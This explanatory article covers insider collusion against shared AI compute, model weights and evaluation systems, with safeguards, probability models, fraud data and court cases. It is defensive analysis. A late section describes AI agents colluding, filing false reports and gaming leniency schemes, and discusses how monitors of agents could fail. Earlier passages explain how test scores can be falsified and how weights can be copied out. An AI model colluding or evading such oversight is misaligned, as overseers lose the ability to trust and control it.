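# Insider collusion and safeguards for shared access to AI compute, weights and evaluation systems

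## What is shared, and who has access to it

Insider collusion is a knowing agreement between two or more insiders to do something forbidden that none of them could do alone, or could do only at greater risk. An insider is a person, an organisation or an AI agent with legitimate access to what is being protected. Banks, missile crews and nuclear plants have long had rules that prevent anyone from acting alone, but insiders can still get around such rules by colluding.

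The same danger arises in artificial intelligence (AI), because organisations usually share its most valuable assets, which are compute, model weights and evaluation systems. A developer often rents a cloud company's machines to train and run its model, and may let an outside institute test it. In proposals for joint international projects, several states would share a single system. Access to each type of asset gives people different powers.

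### Compute, weights and evaluation systems

Compute is the specialised chips, and the machines and networks around them, on which developers train and run AI models. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that large-scale AI work often needs thousands of such chips in one data centre. They use the word "cluster" for any amount of compute that works as a single system. Someone with access to a cluster can submit programs, called jobs, to run on it. A job might train a new model, run an existing one for customers, or do something that nobody approved.

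How much a person can do in a data centre depends on which part of it they can access. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides a data centre's computing environment into four zones: one for computing, one for storage, one through which users and administrators log in, and one from which administrators manage the rest. A researcher who logs in through the login zone can use the chips. An administrator in the management zone can also decide who else may use the chips, and controls the monitoring that would show the administrator's own actions.

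Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only the hardware and the model's architecture (the layout of the network that the weights fit into) to run the model freely. They might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

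Using a model, copying its weights and changing them are separate powers. Someone who can only send a model questions and read its answers has no direct access to the weights, and RAND observed that most work with a model does not require unrestricted read access to them. Someone who can copy the weights can run the model where the developer cannot see it. Someone who can change the weights can retrain the model, which matters for safety because many of its safeguards are in the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that whoever obtains the weights could remove those safeguards and redistribute the modified model. An insider could also secretly alter the weights in place, changing the model that everyone else relies on.

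According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But RAND had counted at least one leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The two statements are consistent if a leak differs from a theft. That distinction is hard to draw for insiders, who can pass on a copy they already hold without breaking in.

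An evaluation system consists of the test questions, graders, logs, test environments and model access that people use to measure what a model can and will do. A grader is the person, program or other model that scores the answers. Someone who sees the questions in advance can train the model on the answers. Someone who sets up the test can choose conditions that make the model do badly or well, and someone who reports the results can change the score. The government or customer who reads the final score may be unable to tell that any of this happened.

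### The insiders, by position

Researchers at the developer need the model for their daily work, but many only need to run it. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some said the weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. There are fewer system administrators than researchers, but they have wider access. They manage accounts, backups and logs, so the people best placed to copy something may also keep the records that would show it was copied. Executives rarely open files themselves, but they can appoint the administrators, grant exceptions and rewrite the rules.

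Any of these people might misuse their access. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists grievance, ideology and work for a foreign power among the motives. It adds that even leading developers have acknowledged they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those cooperating with a state's intelligence service. RAND's five-level security scale includes protection against insiders only from the third level up.

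The cloud operator runs the machines, so it has powers over them that a customer's password cannot block. Guo and Tomlinson describe one source of these powers, the baseboard management controller, a small separate processor on a server's main circuit board. Administrators can use it to restart the machine, update its built-in software and control how it starts up, independently of the operating system that the customer sees. The chip maker's access is less direct. Its staff may never enter the building, but they write the chip's lowest layer of software, and a flaw or hidden function there can bypass many of the controls above it.

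Outside evaluators also count as insiders. Most can only query the model, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access, but some tests require more access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a malicious evaluator who receives a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and uses it to help with a cyberattack.

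Partner states would have access under a treaty or a joint project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping a model's weights at a small number of sites and protecting them against insiders in a way that another party can verify. Unlike the other insiders, a state can use its powers over people and companies on its own soil. RAND cautioned that developers will find their weights much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using such powers.

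The newest insiders are AI agents, which are model-based programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Guo and Tomlinson count them as insiders because they act autonomously. To do their tasks, agents often hold credentials, the passwords or digital tokens that give access to accounts and files. An agent with an administrator's credentials can do whatever the administrator's account allows.

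### An example with three parties

Suppose a developer has trained a model whose weights fill a 1-terabyte file. A public institute has written a secret test set to find out whether the model can do something dangerous. A cloud operator runs the cluster where the model is stored and where the institute tests it. The case is invented, but the size is realistic, since RAND put frontier models in the terabyte range in 2024. Guo and Tomlinson describe a similar relationship between users, model owners and operators as a three-way "Trust Dilemma", in which each party has something to protect from the others.

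Suppose also that there are no safeguards beyond ordinary passwords, and that the developer's administrators manage the shared storage.

| | The cluster | The model | The test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Runs any job it likes | Reads, copies and changes the weights | Can read the questions once the institute loads them |
| Institute | Runs its tests | Sends questions and reads answers; can copy the file if its account reaches the folder | Writes the questions, grades the answers and reports the result |
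| Cloud operator | Starts, stops and reconfigures every machine; can edit the logs | Can copy the weights from disk or memory | Can copy the questions from disk or memory |

Neither of the other two parties gave the operator permission to read anything, but it can reach almost everything because the files are stored on its disks and pass through its machines' memory. The institute has the least access to the model but the most control over the result, because nobody else can check its score without seeing the questions.

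Copying a terabyte over a network connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 13 minutes. RAND reasoned that the large size of frontier models should make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent, while Guo and Tomlinson stress how fast data can leave an AI data centre. The two views are compatible, because a terabyte transfer is conspicuous on a link that normally carries short text answers but not on one that moves training data all day.

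Without safeguards, few insiders need an accomplice. One technician at the cloud operator could take the model, and one employee of the institute could falsify the score. Collusion becomes the main worry only once safeguards stop individuals from doing such things alone.

### Keys, signatures and protected hardware

Most of those safeguards depend on a few tools from cryptography and chip design. The most basic is encryption, which uses a secret number called a key to make data unreadable. Nobody can feasibly reverse the process without the key. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2025) compares a key to the combination of a safe, because even the strongest safe is no use against an adversary who knows the combination. If the developer encrypts its weights, a cloud operator without the key can copy the file but can't read it. The key then has to stay secret, because anyone who learns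 it can read every copy. Keys are commonly 256 bits (32 bytes) long, about thirty billion times smaller than the file they protect.

Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, the signer creates a digital signature with a private key, and other people verify it with the corresponding public key. If the institute signs its test report, any reader can use the signature to confirm that someone with the institute's private key signed the report and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the report is true.

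A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file. If the hash function is well designed, nobody can feasibly find a file that matches a given hash, or two different files with the same hash. The institute can therefore publish the hash of its secret test set before the test and show the questions to an inspector afterwards. The inspector recomputes the hash to check whether the institute changed any questions. The hash can't be used to detect copying, because a copy of the test set has the same hash as the original.

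NIST's *Hardware Security Module (HSM)* defines a hardware security module as a physical device that safeguards and manages cryptographic keys and does the cryptographic work itself. In the usual design, the key never leaves the device. An authorised user sends in data and gets back the decrypted or signed result, and so can use the key without being able to take it. RAND recommended that engineers develop similar devices for machine learning.

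All this protects data in storage or in transit. But a chip has to decrypt the weights to run a model, and whoever controls the machine might read them while they are decrypted. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected area of a processor, meant to stop the machine's operator from reading or changing its contents. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step for protecting weights, though RAND judged that the technology was not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

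The developer still has to know that the distant machine really has such an area and is running the right software in it. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which device it is and which software it is running, supplies that knowledge. In outline it works like this:

1. The chip maker builds a private key into each chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts a program in the protected area, the chip computes a hash of that program.
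3. The chip signs the hash with its private key and sends the statement to the developer.
4. The developer verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it approved.
5. If they match, the developer sends the key to the weights into the protected area, over an encrypted channel.

If every step works, the cloud operator in the example can run the model but cannot read its weights. This protection depends on the key inside the chip. Engineers call such a key a root of trust, a term for any key, device or person that every later check depends on and that nothing else checks. The chip maker's ability to read the weights therefore matters more once the cloud operator can't read them.

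### Three safeguards and the problem of copies

Dual control requires two authorised people from the same organisation to take part in a sensitive action. Under the PCI Security Standards Council's *dual control* entry, in a glossary for the payment-card industry, no single person may access or use the protected material, such as a cryptographic key. Mutual consent requires separate organisations or states to agree to an action, and any of them can refuse. Independent custody means placing an asset, its key or its record with a party that has no stake in its misuse. In the example, two of the developer's administrators might have to approve any export of the weights, and the developer and the institute might both have to agree before a new version of the model runs on the cluster. A fourth organisation might keep the logs.

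Rules of this kind originally protected physical objects. An inventory will reveal the theft of a gold bar, but it will not reveal that someone has copied the developer's terabyte of model weights, because the original file stays in place with the same size and hash, and the model keeps answering its users. Recovery is also hard, because a developer that gets one copy back cannot know how many others exist. The test set is even harder to protect, since an employee can memorize some of the questions.

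Sastry and colleagues attribute this difference to the nature of the goods. Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, and one person's use of them leaves no less for others, whereas chips are physical objects that an owner can stop others from using. Two jobs also cannot use the same chip time. If someone runs an unapproved job on the shared cluster, other jobs lose those hours, and accurate usage records will show them.

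## What collusion is, and what holds it together

Suppose the developer in the three-party example adopts dual control, so that two of its administrators must approve any export of the weights. One administrator can no longer take the model alone, but two can if they agree to. This is collusion because they knowingly agree to it, and the insiders who take part are a coalition.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) defines collusion more broadly, as any undesired cooperation, including the tacit kind, in which firms match each other's prices without communicating. That definition suits a competition regulator, because high prices do the same harm whether or not anyone agreed to them. The narrower definition is more useful for choosing safeguards, because a two-person rule can also fail when only one of the two people means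 harm, and that failure needs a different remedy from collusion.

### Testing the definition on hard cases

A technician at the cloud operator who copies the weights from disk on her own commits theft but not collusion. Selling the copy to a foreign buyer does not make it collusion, because the buyer was never an insider. The safeguard is to limit what she can do alone, for example by encrypting the weights or requiring a second person for every export.

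Suppose Ana, one of the developer's administrators, asks another, Ben, to approve an export to the backup site, but the address she gives him belongs to someone else. Ben checks the request, finds nothing wrong and approves it. This is not collusion, because Ben doesn't know he is helping with a theft. Paying people to report conspiracies wouldn't help, since he knows of nothing to report. He needs to see what the machine is about to do, from a source that Ana doesn't control.

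Suppose instead that Ben knows where the file is going and approves the export because someone has threatened his family. He has not meaningfully agreed, and he would stop the export if he safely could. Harsher punishment would only add a second threat. He needs a way to raise the alarm without the person threatening him finding out, or a fellow approver in another country whom the same threat doesn't reach. Coercion can be hard to distinguish from collusion. A manager who hints that refusing would hurt Ben's career is also threatening him, and real colluders may claim afterwards that they felt pressured. A fair test is whether Ben had a safe way to report the request and chose not to use it.

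If Ben approves forty requests a day without opening them, Ana doesn't have to deceive him. That is negligence, and the developer can reduce it by sending him fewer requests or by occasionally including a false one that a careful approver would reject. But if Ana pays him not to look, the same unread approval is collusion. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes this kind of collusion, in which the supervisor takes a payment and stops monitoring, from the standard kind, in which the supervisor and the person supervised agree to misrepresent what the supervision found. An approval log would look the same whether Ben was negligent or bribed, so an investigator would need other evidence, such as payments or a pattern of favours.

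Ana and Ben may also break the rule in good faith. If they misread it and believe it permits the export, they aren't colluding, because collusion requires knowing that the rule forbids it. The remedy is a clearer rule. If they know the rule forbids the export but go ahead to rescue customers during an outage, they are colluding. The definition doesn't depend on motive, because well-meaning people can also do permanent harm. For example, two administrators might publish the weights because they sincerely think the public should have them, and nobody could recall the copies. The developer can provide a quick emergency procedure that leaves a record, so that people with honest reasons don't have to break the rule during an outage.

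An export ordered by the developer's chief executive can be collusion between people without being collusion between organisations. The executive, Ana and Ben are colluding if all three know that a law or contract forbids the export. If Ana and Ben believe the order is lawful, the executive has deceived them. In both cases, the institute would see the developer as a single insider acting alone, much like the technician. A second signature inside the company adds little protection, because both signatories answer to the chief executive, who can also rewrite the company's rules. Mutual consent and independent custody are needed because someone outside the company has to be able to refuse. If the leaders of the developer and the cloud operator agree to run a forbidden job and hide it from the institute, the two organisations are colluding, even if nobody in either company disobeyed an order.

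### The chance that two insiders are corrupt

In this example, a corrupt administrator is one who would join a theft if asked. Suppose each administrator has an illustrative 1% chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that Ana and Ben are both corrupt is then 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%.

The risk is much larger if the developer lets any two of its fifty administrators approve an export. The chance that none of the fifty is corrupt is 0.99⁵⁰, about 60.5%. The chance that exactly one is corrupt is 50 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹, about 30.6%. That leaves a chance of about 8.9% that two or more are corrupt.

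| Who must approve | Chance that enough of them are corrupt |
|---|---|
| One named person | 1% |
| Any one of fifty | 39.5% |
| Two named people | 0.01% |
| Two named people, with a 0.1% chance that a shared cause corrupts both | 0.11% |
| Any two of ten | 0.4% |
| Any two of fifty | 8.9% |

In a group of fifty, requiring two people to approve still cuts the risk from 39.5% to 8.9%. But most of the protection comes from limiting who the two can be. On these figures, letting any two of the fifty approve is riskier than letting one named person approve alone.

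The least realistic assumption is that Ana and Ben would be corrupted independently. They might belong to the same circle of friends, resent the same round of layoffs or work for the same foreign service. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that some shared cause corrupts both of them. The chance that both are corrupted becomes 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 0.11%, which is eleven times the original figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared cause, so the developer would gain more by choosing approvers from different teams, with different managers, than by making each person slightly more trustworthy.

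The table also leaves out the need for two corrupt people to find each other. In about 85% of the cases where at least two of the fifty are corrupt, exactly two are. If one of them sounds out a colleague at random, the chance of picking the other is 1 in 49, and any of the 48 honest colleagues might report the approach. Seen this way, 8.9% is too high. It could also be too low, because a friend's persuasion or a large debt can corrupt someone who was honest when hired.

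### What fraud records show

Records of ordinary workplace fraud suggest that insiders find partners quite often. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, surveys its members about fraud cases they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, and 49% of them involved two or more perpetrators.

| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss | Loss that three-quarters of cases exceeded |
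|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 | $12,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 | $35,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 | $65,000 |

Three-quarters of the frauds by three or more people cost more than the median fraud by one person. ACFE thinks groups do more damage partly because they are better at getting past controls. That is plausible, but people may also organise only when there is a lot to take, because they have to share the proceeds. Groups are also common in corruption and false accounting, which both tend to be expensive. The table therefore doesn't show how the loss from a given fraud would change if one more person joined it.

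The partners were often people the victim did not employ. Other employees took part in 48% of collusive cases, vendors in 29% and customers in 11%. The median loss was $200,000 when the partner was another employee, and higher when it was a vendor or customer. For shared AI assets, the cloud operator is one of the developer's vendors. Requiring two of the developer's own staff to approve access would not prevent one of them from colluding with someone at the cloud operator, if the operator's access lets them bypass the developer's approval system.

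These figures transfer only loosely to AI laboratories, partly because of the survey method. ACFE asked each investigator to describe the largest case they had recently completed, and included a case only if the investigator was reasonably sure who did it. Since groups tend to cause larger losses, asking for the largest case probably inflates the share of cases that involve groups. The survey omits undetected frauds. It also omits employees who never committed fraud, so it can't be used to estimate the probability that a given employee is corrupt. Only 15 of the cases in its breakdown by department came from research and development.

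AI assets also differ from money. Copying weights doesn't leave a gap in the accounts, as missing money eventually does, so the share of thefts that are discovered may be much smaller. Fraudsters by definition want personal gain, but someone who takes model weights may be acting for a government or a cause. And a median loss in dollars is a poor guide to the harm from a single theft that could spread a dangerous model to everyone who wants it. The survey does support the modest conclusion that organisations shouldn't assume collusion is so rare that requiring a second signature makes the risk negligible.

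### Why members stay in a coalition

A colluder must find a partner and keep that partner loyal. Each member has reason to stay as long as their share of the gains, minus the expected penalty, exceeds what they would get for reporting.

Suppose Ana and Ben would each get $1 million from selling the weights. They put the chance of getting caught at 20%, and each dreads the punishment as much as losing $3 million. Staying in the plan is then worth $400,000 to each of them ($1 million minus 20% of $3 million). If Ben reports the plan without immunity, he faces the punishment himself, so he keeps quiet. If he has immunity, he gives up only the $400,000 by reporting, so any larger reward should persuade him to report.

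Mistrust can break the coalition even when there is no reward for reporting. Suppose Ana thinks there is a chance *b* that Ben will report first, in which case she gets no money and is certain to be punished. The plan is now worth (1 − *b*) × $400,000 − *b* × $3 million to her, which falls below zero once *b* passes about 12%. Above that point, reporting is Ana's better choice if the first person to report gets immunity.

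Larger coalitions are more fragile because each extra member needs a share of the gains and might talk. If each member has an independent 5% chance of reporting, the chance that nobody does is 90% for a coalition of two, 77% for five and 60% for ten.

The calculation doesn't fit everyone. An employee working for a foreign intelligence service may expect it to get him out of the country, which lowers the penalty, and money may not sway a committed idealist. Rank also matters. According to ACFE, owners and executives who committed fraud received no internal punishment in 12% of cases, compared with 2% for both managers and other employees.

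Idowu and colleagues list the conditions under which economists expect collusion to last. Collusion is easier when a few people deal with each other repeatedly and can observe one another, when the stakes are high and the mutual gain is clear, and when outsiders can't easily enter the group. Members also need to be able to detect and punish cheating, and outside monitoring has to be weak. A small team of administrators with access to the weights fits several of these conditions. Some experts interviewed by RAND supported cutting the number of people with access into the low tens. That would leave fewer possible pairs of colluders, but the people who remain may know and trust each other much better.

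### Supervisors who side with the people they supervise

Many safeguards assign one person to check another, but the checker can join a coalition too. Tirole (1985) analysed this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper published as a journal article in 1986. The model has three levels. The principal, such as a factory owner, is at the top and can't see how hard the worker works. The worker, whom Tirole calls the agent (here, a person and not an AI program), is at the bottom. A supervisor between them sees evidence of the worker's effort and reports it to the owner.

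In one of Tirole's examples, the worker makes parts, the supervisor inspects a sample, and the owner sees only that the parts arrived. The model works out differently depending on which payments the owner can see:

1. If the owner can see every payment, he can pay the supervisor a fixed wage. The supervisor then gains nothing by lying, so the owner can trust the report and pay the worker less for each faulty part. In effect, he learns what the supervisor knows for the price of one wage.
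2. If the supervisor and the worker can make hidden payments to each other, they have a better option. Suppose each reported fault costs the worker $100. He would gladly pay the supervisor $50 to leave one out, and both come out $50 ahead.
3. The owner expects this and learns nothing from a clean report. In this extreme example the supervisor is useless, and the owner wouldn't hire one.

The reward for colluding need not be money, and Tirole expected that it usually wouldn't be. As evidence he cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied two French organisations, one of them the state tobacco monopoly. Crozier found that foremen mostly sided with their workers and were a poor source of information about their own workshops. An evaluator who wants to be invited back, or an administrator who will need a favour next month, may have similar reasons to be lenient.

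The owner could try to outbid the worker by paying the supervisor more than $100 for each fault reported. That might make honest reporting worthwhile, but it would also reward a supervisor who invents faults. Kessler's *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (2000) shows that, in a similar three-level model, possible collusion costs the owner nothing extra if the supervisor's report is "hard" information. In this literature, that usually means evidence that the supervisor can hide but can't fabricate. An AI laboratory may not meet the conditions of this stylised model, but the result suggests that a checker should have to hand over evidence that others can verify, such as a signed log, and not only a verdict.

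Tirole noted that hidden payments do no harm in one case, when the outcome is a sum of money and a supervisor who is indifferent to risk takes on all the gains and losses. The supervisor then bears the full cost of any lie. This arrangement can't work for model weights, because no supervisor could cover the loss if a dangerous model escaped.

### Measures aimed at the coalition

*Rotation.* Tirole argued that long relationships help people enforce secret agreements, which he saw as one reason organisations use outside consultants and mobile corps of civil servants. Idowu and colleagues add that regulators rotate their staff so that no overseer grows too close to the people being regulated. In the ACFE survey, organisations that rotated jobs or made employees take holidays had a median loss of $65,000 and took a median of 8 months to find the fraud, compared with $128,000 and 12 months for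 the others. But large organisations are four times as likely as small ones to have such a policy, and they also have more of nearly every other control, so rotation may explain only part of the difference.

Rotation also gives more people access, which is a bigger problem when the asset can be copied. If the developer replaces its two approvers every year, ten pairs hold access over ten years, and the chance that at least one pair is corrupt rises from 0.01% to about 0.1%. A single corrupt pair could make a permanent copy of the weights. Rotation is therefore worth doing only if people become more likely to collude the longer they work together, by enough to outweigh the risk of giving more people access. That seems likely for close colleagues, but nobody has measured it for AI developers.

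*Random pairing.* The system can pick Ana's approver at random from the other 49 administrators instead of letting her choose. If Ben is her only accomplice, she has a 1 in 49 chance of getting him. This protection disappears if she can withdraw a request and try again without anyone noticing, since 34 attempts would give her an even chance. The system therefore has to record withdrawn requests and flag a run of them. Random pairing is better than free choice within the same group, but it is not obviously better than one well-chosen pair, because it involves all fifty people in approvals. It also doesn't protect against a cause that corrupts the whole group.

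Competition authorities have used immunity and rewards against cartels, groups of firms that secretly fix prices. Under a leniency programme, the first member to confess escapes punishment, and later ones get smaller reductions or none. Idowu and colleagues describe the European truck cartel, which the European Commission fined 2.93 billion euros in 2016. MAN received full immunity for revealing the cartel and avoided a fine of around 1.2 billion euros. They also cite Nyreröd and Spagnolo, whose research on US financial regulation suggests that paying informants a share of the fines can substantially increase the number of high-quality tips.

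The truck case shows that a large company will betray its partners if immunity is worth enough, but not how many cartels the programme prevented. A rise in confessions could mean either that authorities are catching more cartels or that there are more cartels to catch. The evidence on rewards inside companies is weaker still. Only 14% of the organisations in the ACFE survey offered them. Those organisations had a median loss of $100,000, only slightly less than the $108,000 for the rest, although they found the fraud in 8 months instead of 12.

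Timing also makes leniency less effective against weight theft. A price cartel has to keep cooperating for years, so its members have many chances to confess while confession can still limit the damage. Copying the weights may take only minutes. Insiders need a reason to report before the copying starts, perhaps when one first approaches another, so it makes sense to reward reports of an approach as well as reports of a completed theft. A forbidden training run that occupies a cluster for weeks is more like a cartel, and leniency should work better against it.

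Vetting can reduce the number of corrupt people, and may catch a shared cause such as a tie to a foreign service. *AI Security Priorities* lists personnel vetting adapted to sensitive AI capabilities among the areas where governments and developers need to work together. But many future offenders look clean when they apply. In the ACFE survey, 64% of the organisations that suffered fraud had run a background check on the perpetrator before hiring, and 88% of those checks raised no concerns. The 88% isn't a failure rate for vetting as a whole, because the survey leaves out people whom the checks kept from being hired. Still, an organisation needs some way to notice what changes after hiring.

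Monitoring staff more closely can help detect collusion, but it can also discourage honest people from speaking up. An employee who thinks the company reads every message may hesitate to report a manager, particularly if that manager also controls the logs. The loss could be serious, because tips first exposed 43% of the frauds in the ACFE survey, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Most people now submit tips by email or web form, which an employer can easily monitor. Among the survey's 397 cases from sub-Saharan Africa, tips first exposed 45% and automated monitoring of transactions or data only 3%.

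Monitoring has some value. Organisations that proactively analysed their data had a median loss of $70,000, against $150,000 for those that didn't. The survey can't show how many honest reports monitoring suppressed, though, because nobody counts reports that were never made. A sensible compromise is to keep detailed records of what happens to the weights and chips, leave private conversations unmonitored, and let staff report to someone outside the company. Idowu and colleagues cite as precedents a 2019 European Union directive that requires safe reporting channels and protection against retaliation, and the European Commission's anonymous encrypted reporting tool.

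### Applying these measures to AI agents

Developers could try versions of the same measures on insiders that are AI agents. Idowu and colleagues sort human methods into sanctions, leniency and whistleblowing, monitoring and auditing, market design, and governance, and propose an equivalent of each. Operators could lower an agent's reward during training when it colludes, or take away its tools. They could grant immunity to the first agent that hands over logs of a collusive scheme, or run separate agents whose only task is to detect collusion. They could also change the model version or the agents' partners, much as an employer rotates staff.

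Most of this is still only a proposal. One of the few tests the paper describes is a simulation by Chica and colleagues, in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without any agreement. When the researchers penalised programs for charging more than the market average, collusion fell sharply, and it almost vanished at large penalties. That is encouraging, but the simulation had an average price to compare against, and it is much harder to say what an honest pattern of approvals looks like in a data centre.

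Offering leniency to agents that confess raises particular difficulties. An agent may help to produce a collusive result without representing it as collusion, and so have nothing to confess. This behaviour falls outside the definition used for human insiders, which requires knowledge, so a safeguard against it has to test for outcomes rather than intentions. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents might also file false reports against rivals, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards. Punishment is a weak threat too, because a developer can copy, reset or slightly modify an agent, and it is unclear whether the result is still the agent that broke the rule.

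The arithmetic for fifty administrators also changes if they are all copies of one model. The copies have the same training and flaws, so an input that corrupts one could well corrupt the others, and approval from a second copy may add almost no protection. Idowu and colleagues recommend using models with different designs, training and suppliers, and cite work by Keppo and colleagues in which such diversity reduced collusion among language-model agents. But using different suppliers doesn't guarantee independence, because their models may have learned from much of the same data.

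## How compute and weights could be misused

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets. He took designs for the kind of data centre that trains AI models, but no chips or weights. His trial gave the public an unusually detailed account of how an insider stole from an AI developer.

### Theft of designs

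Ding uploaded more than 2,000 confidential pages to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's custom AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. In the same period, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese company and then began founding his own. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

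Judge Vince Chhabria threw out seven counts of economic espionage in August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge upheld seven counts of trade-secret theft. In September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison (NDTV Profit, *Who Is Linwei Ding?*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years, so potential colluders who look at this case may expect a much lighter penalty than the statutory maximum.

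In *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat*, the lawyer McConnell (2026) points out that Ding used routine credentials and approved tools. Such copying can continue for months without setting off alarms meant for outsiders. The theft didn't take great skill. Chhabria found it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), yet the uploads went on for about eleven months.

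A second person may have helped Ding hide his absences. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting his company, an intern used his Google identity card several times to make it look as though he was at the office. The two were colluding in a small way if the intern knew the reason, but Ding may have deceived the intern into thinking it was a harmless favour. Only Ding stood trial, so the proven case is a theft by one person.

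In a case from February 2026, a grand jury indicted three insiders for allegedly stealing trade secrets, according to the Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*. The sisters Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali had both worked at Google, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, worked at another technology company. The three allegedly transferred confidential files on processor security and cryptography to one another's work devices, to personal devices and to Iran. Their employers worked on processors for mobile devices, so the case is not specifically about AI chips.

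If the allegations are true, each partner gave the others access to a company where they did not work and a place to keep files outside the victim company's control. Requiring two approvals for every download at Google would not have made Khosravi's employer any safer.

Google's security systems detected Samaneh Ghandali's activity in August 2023, and the company revoked her access. She then allegedly signed a false statement denying that she had shared anything, while she and Khosravi kept using the copies they already had. They also allegedly photographed hundreds of computer screens. This method is practical for documents but not for weights, because at 4,000 characters a screen, the 1-terabyte file in the three-party example would take 250 million pictures. A single picture could capture a 32-byte encryption key if someone displayed it on a screen.

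### Misuse of compute

An undeclared job is a program that someone runs on a cluster under a false description, or without telling the people entitled to know about it. A researcher can run a small one alone. On a shared cluster of 10,000 chips, for example, a job using 100 chips could pass for ordinary waste, while one using 3,000 would delay other people's work and prompt questions. For the larger job, the researcher needs a manager who will approve the allocation or an administrator at the cloud operator who will leave the hours out of the usage records.

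A worse case involves two insiders from different organisations, such as a developer employee who can access the weights and an operator technician who knows which machines are idle. Together they could run the model for their own purposes without moving the weights out of the building, so a cap on outgoing data would not stop them. Stopping an undeclared job ends most of the harm if it has only used up chip time, but if it has trained a new model, someone may already have copied the result.

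Insiders can also sabotage other users' jobs. Anyone with permission to edit shared software or data could make a training run crash, or make it continue with errors that nobody notices. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on secret tampering with AI systems, does not cover attacks on training infrastructure but describes them as quite plausible, especially in an AI arms race between the United States and China. An accomplice could hide the sabotage by blaming faulty chips, which is believable in a cluster with thousands of them. An accomplice on the victim's own team could also reach parts of the run that the saboteur's account cannot.

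The damage depends mainly on how long the sabotage goes unnoticed. Developers routinely save snapshots of a model during training, called checkpoints, and can restart from the last sound one. If 10,000 chips cost $2 an hour each and the team saves a checkpoint every hour, a crash costs at most $20,000 in chip time. An error that goes unnoticed for three weeks wastes about 5 million chip-hours, or $10 million, and sets the team back three weeks.

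Diversion means sending the hardware itself to someone who should not have it. A technician might remove a few chips and record them as broken. Moving thousands of servers involves orders, invoices, shipping papers and audits, so it usually takes several people.

US prosecutors described such a group in March 2026. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of an American server maker, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The three allegedly arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. A logistics firm repacked the machines in unmarked boxes for shipment to China, which US law forbade without a licence. The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth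 of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025.

The alleged coalition had a way round each of the manufacturer's safeguards. The buyer's executives helped prepare false documents naming their company as the final user, so that the manufacturer would approve the sales. When the manufacturer audited the buyer in August 2025, the conspirators allegedly set out thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers should have been. They later prepared some of the same replicas for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers.

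It is unclear whether the government inspectors were fooled, as the Department of Justice describes an attempt to pass the inspection but does not claim that it succeeded. The indictment also accuses Sun of making false statements to a Commerce officer at the inspection, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Counting labelled boxes was a weak test. An inspector could instead have each server run a program and produce an attestation, which a replica without a working chip could not do.

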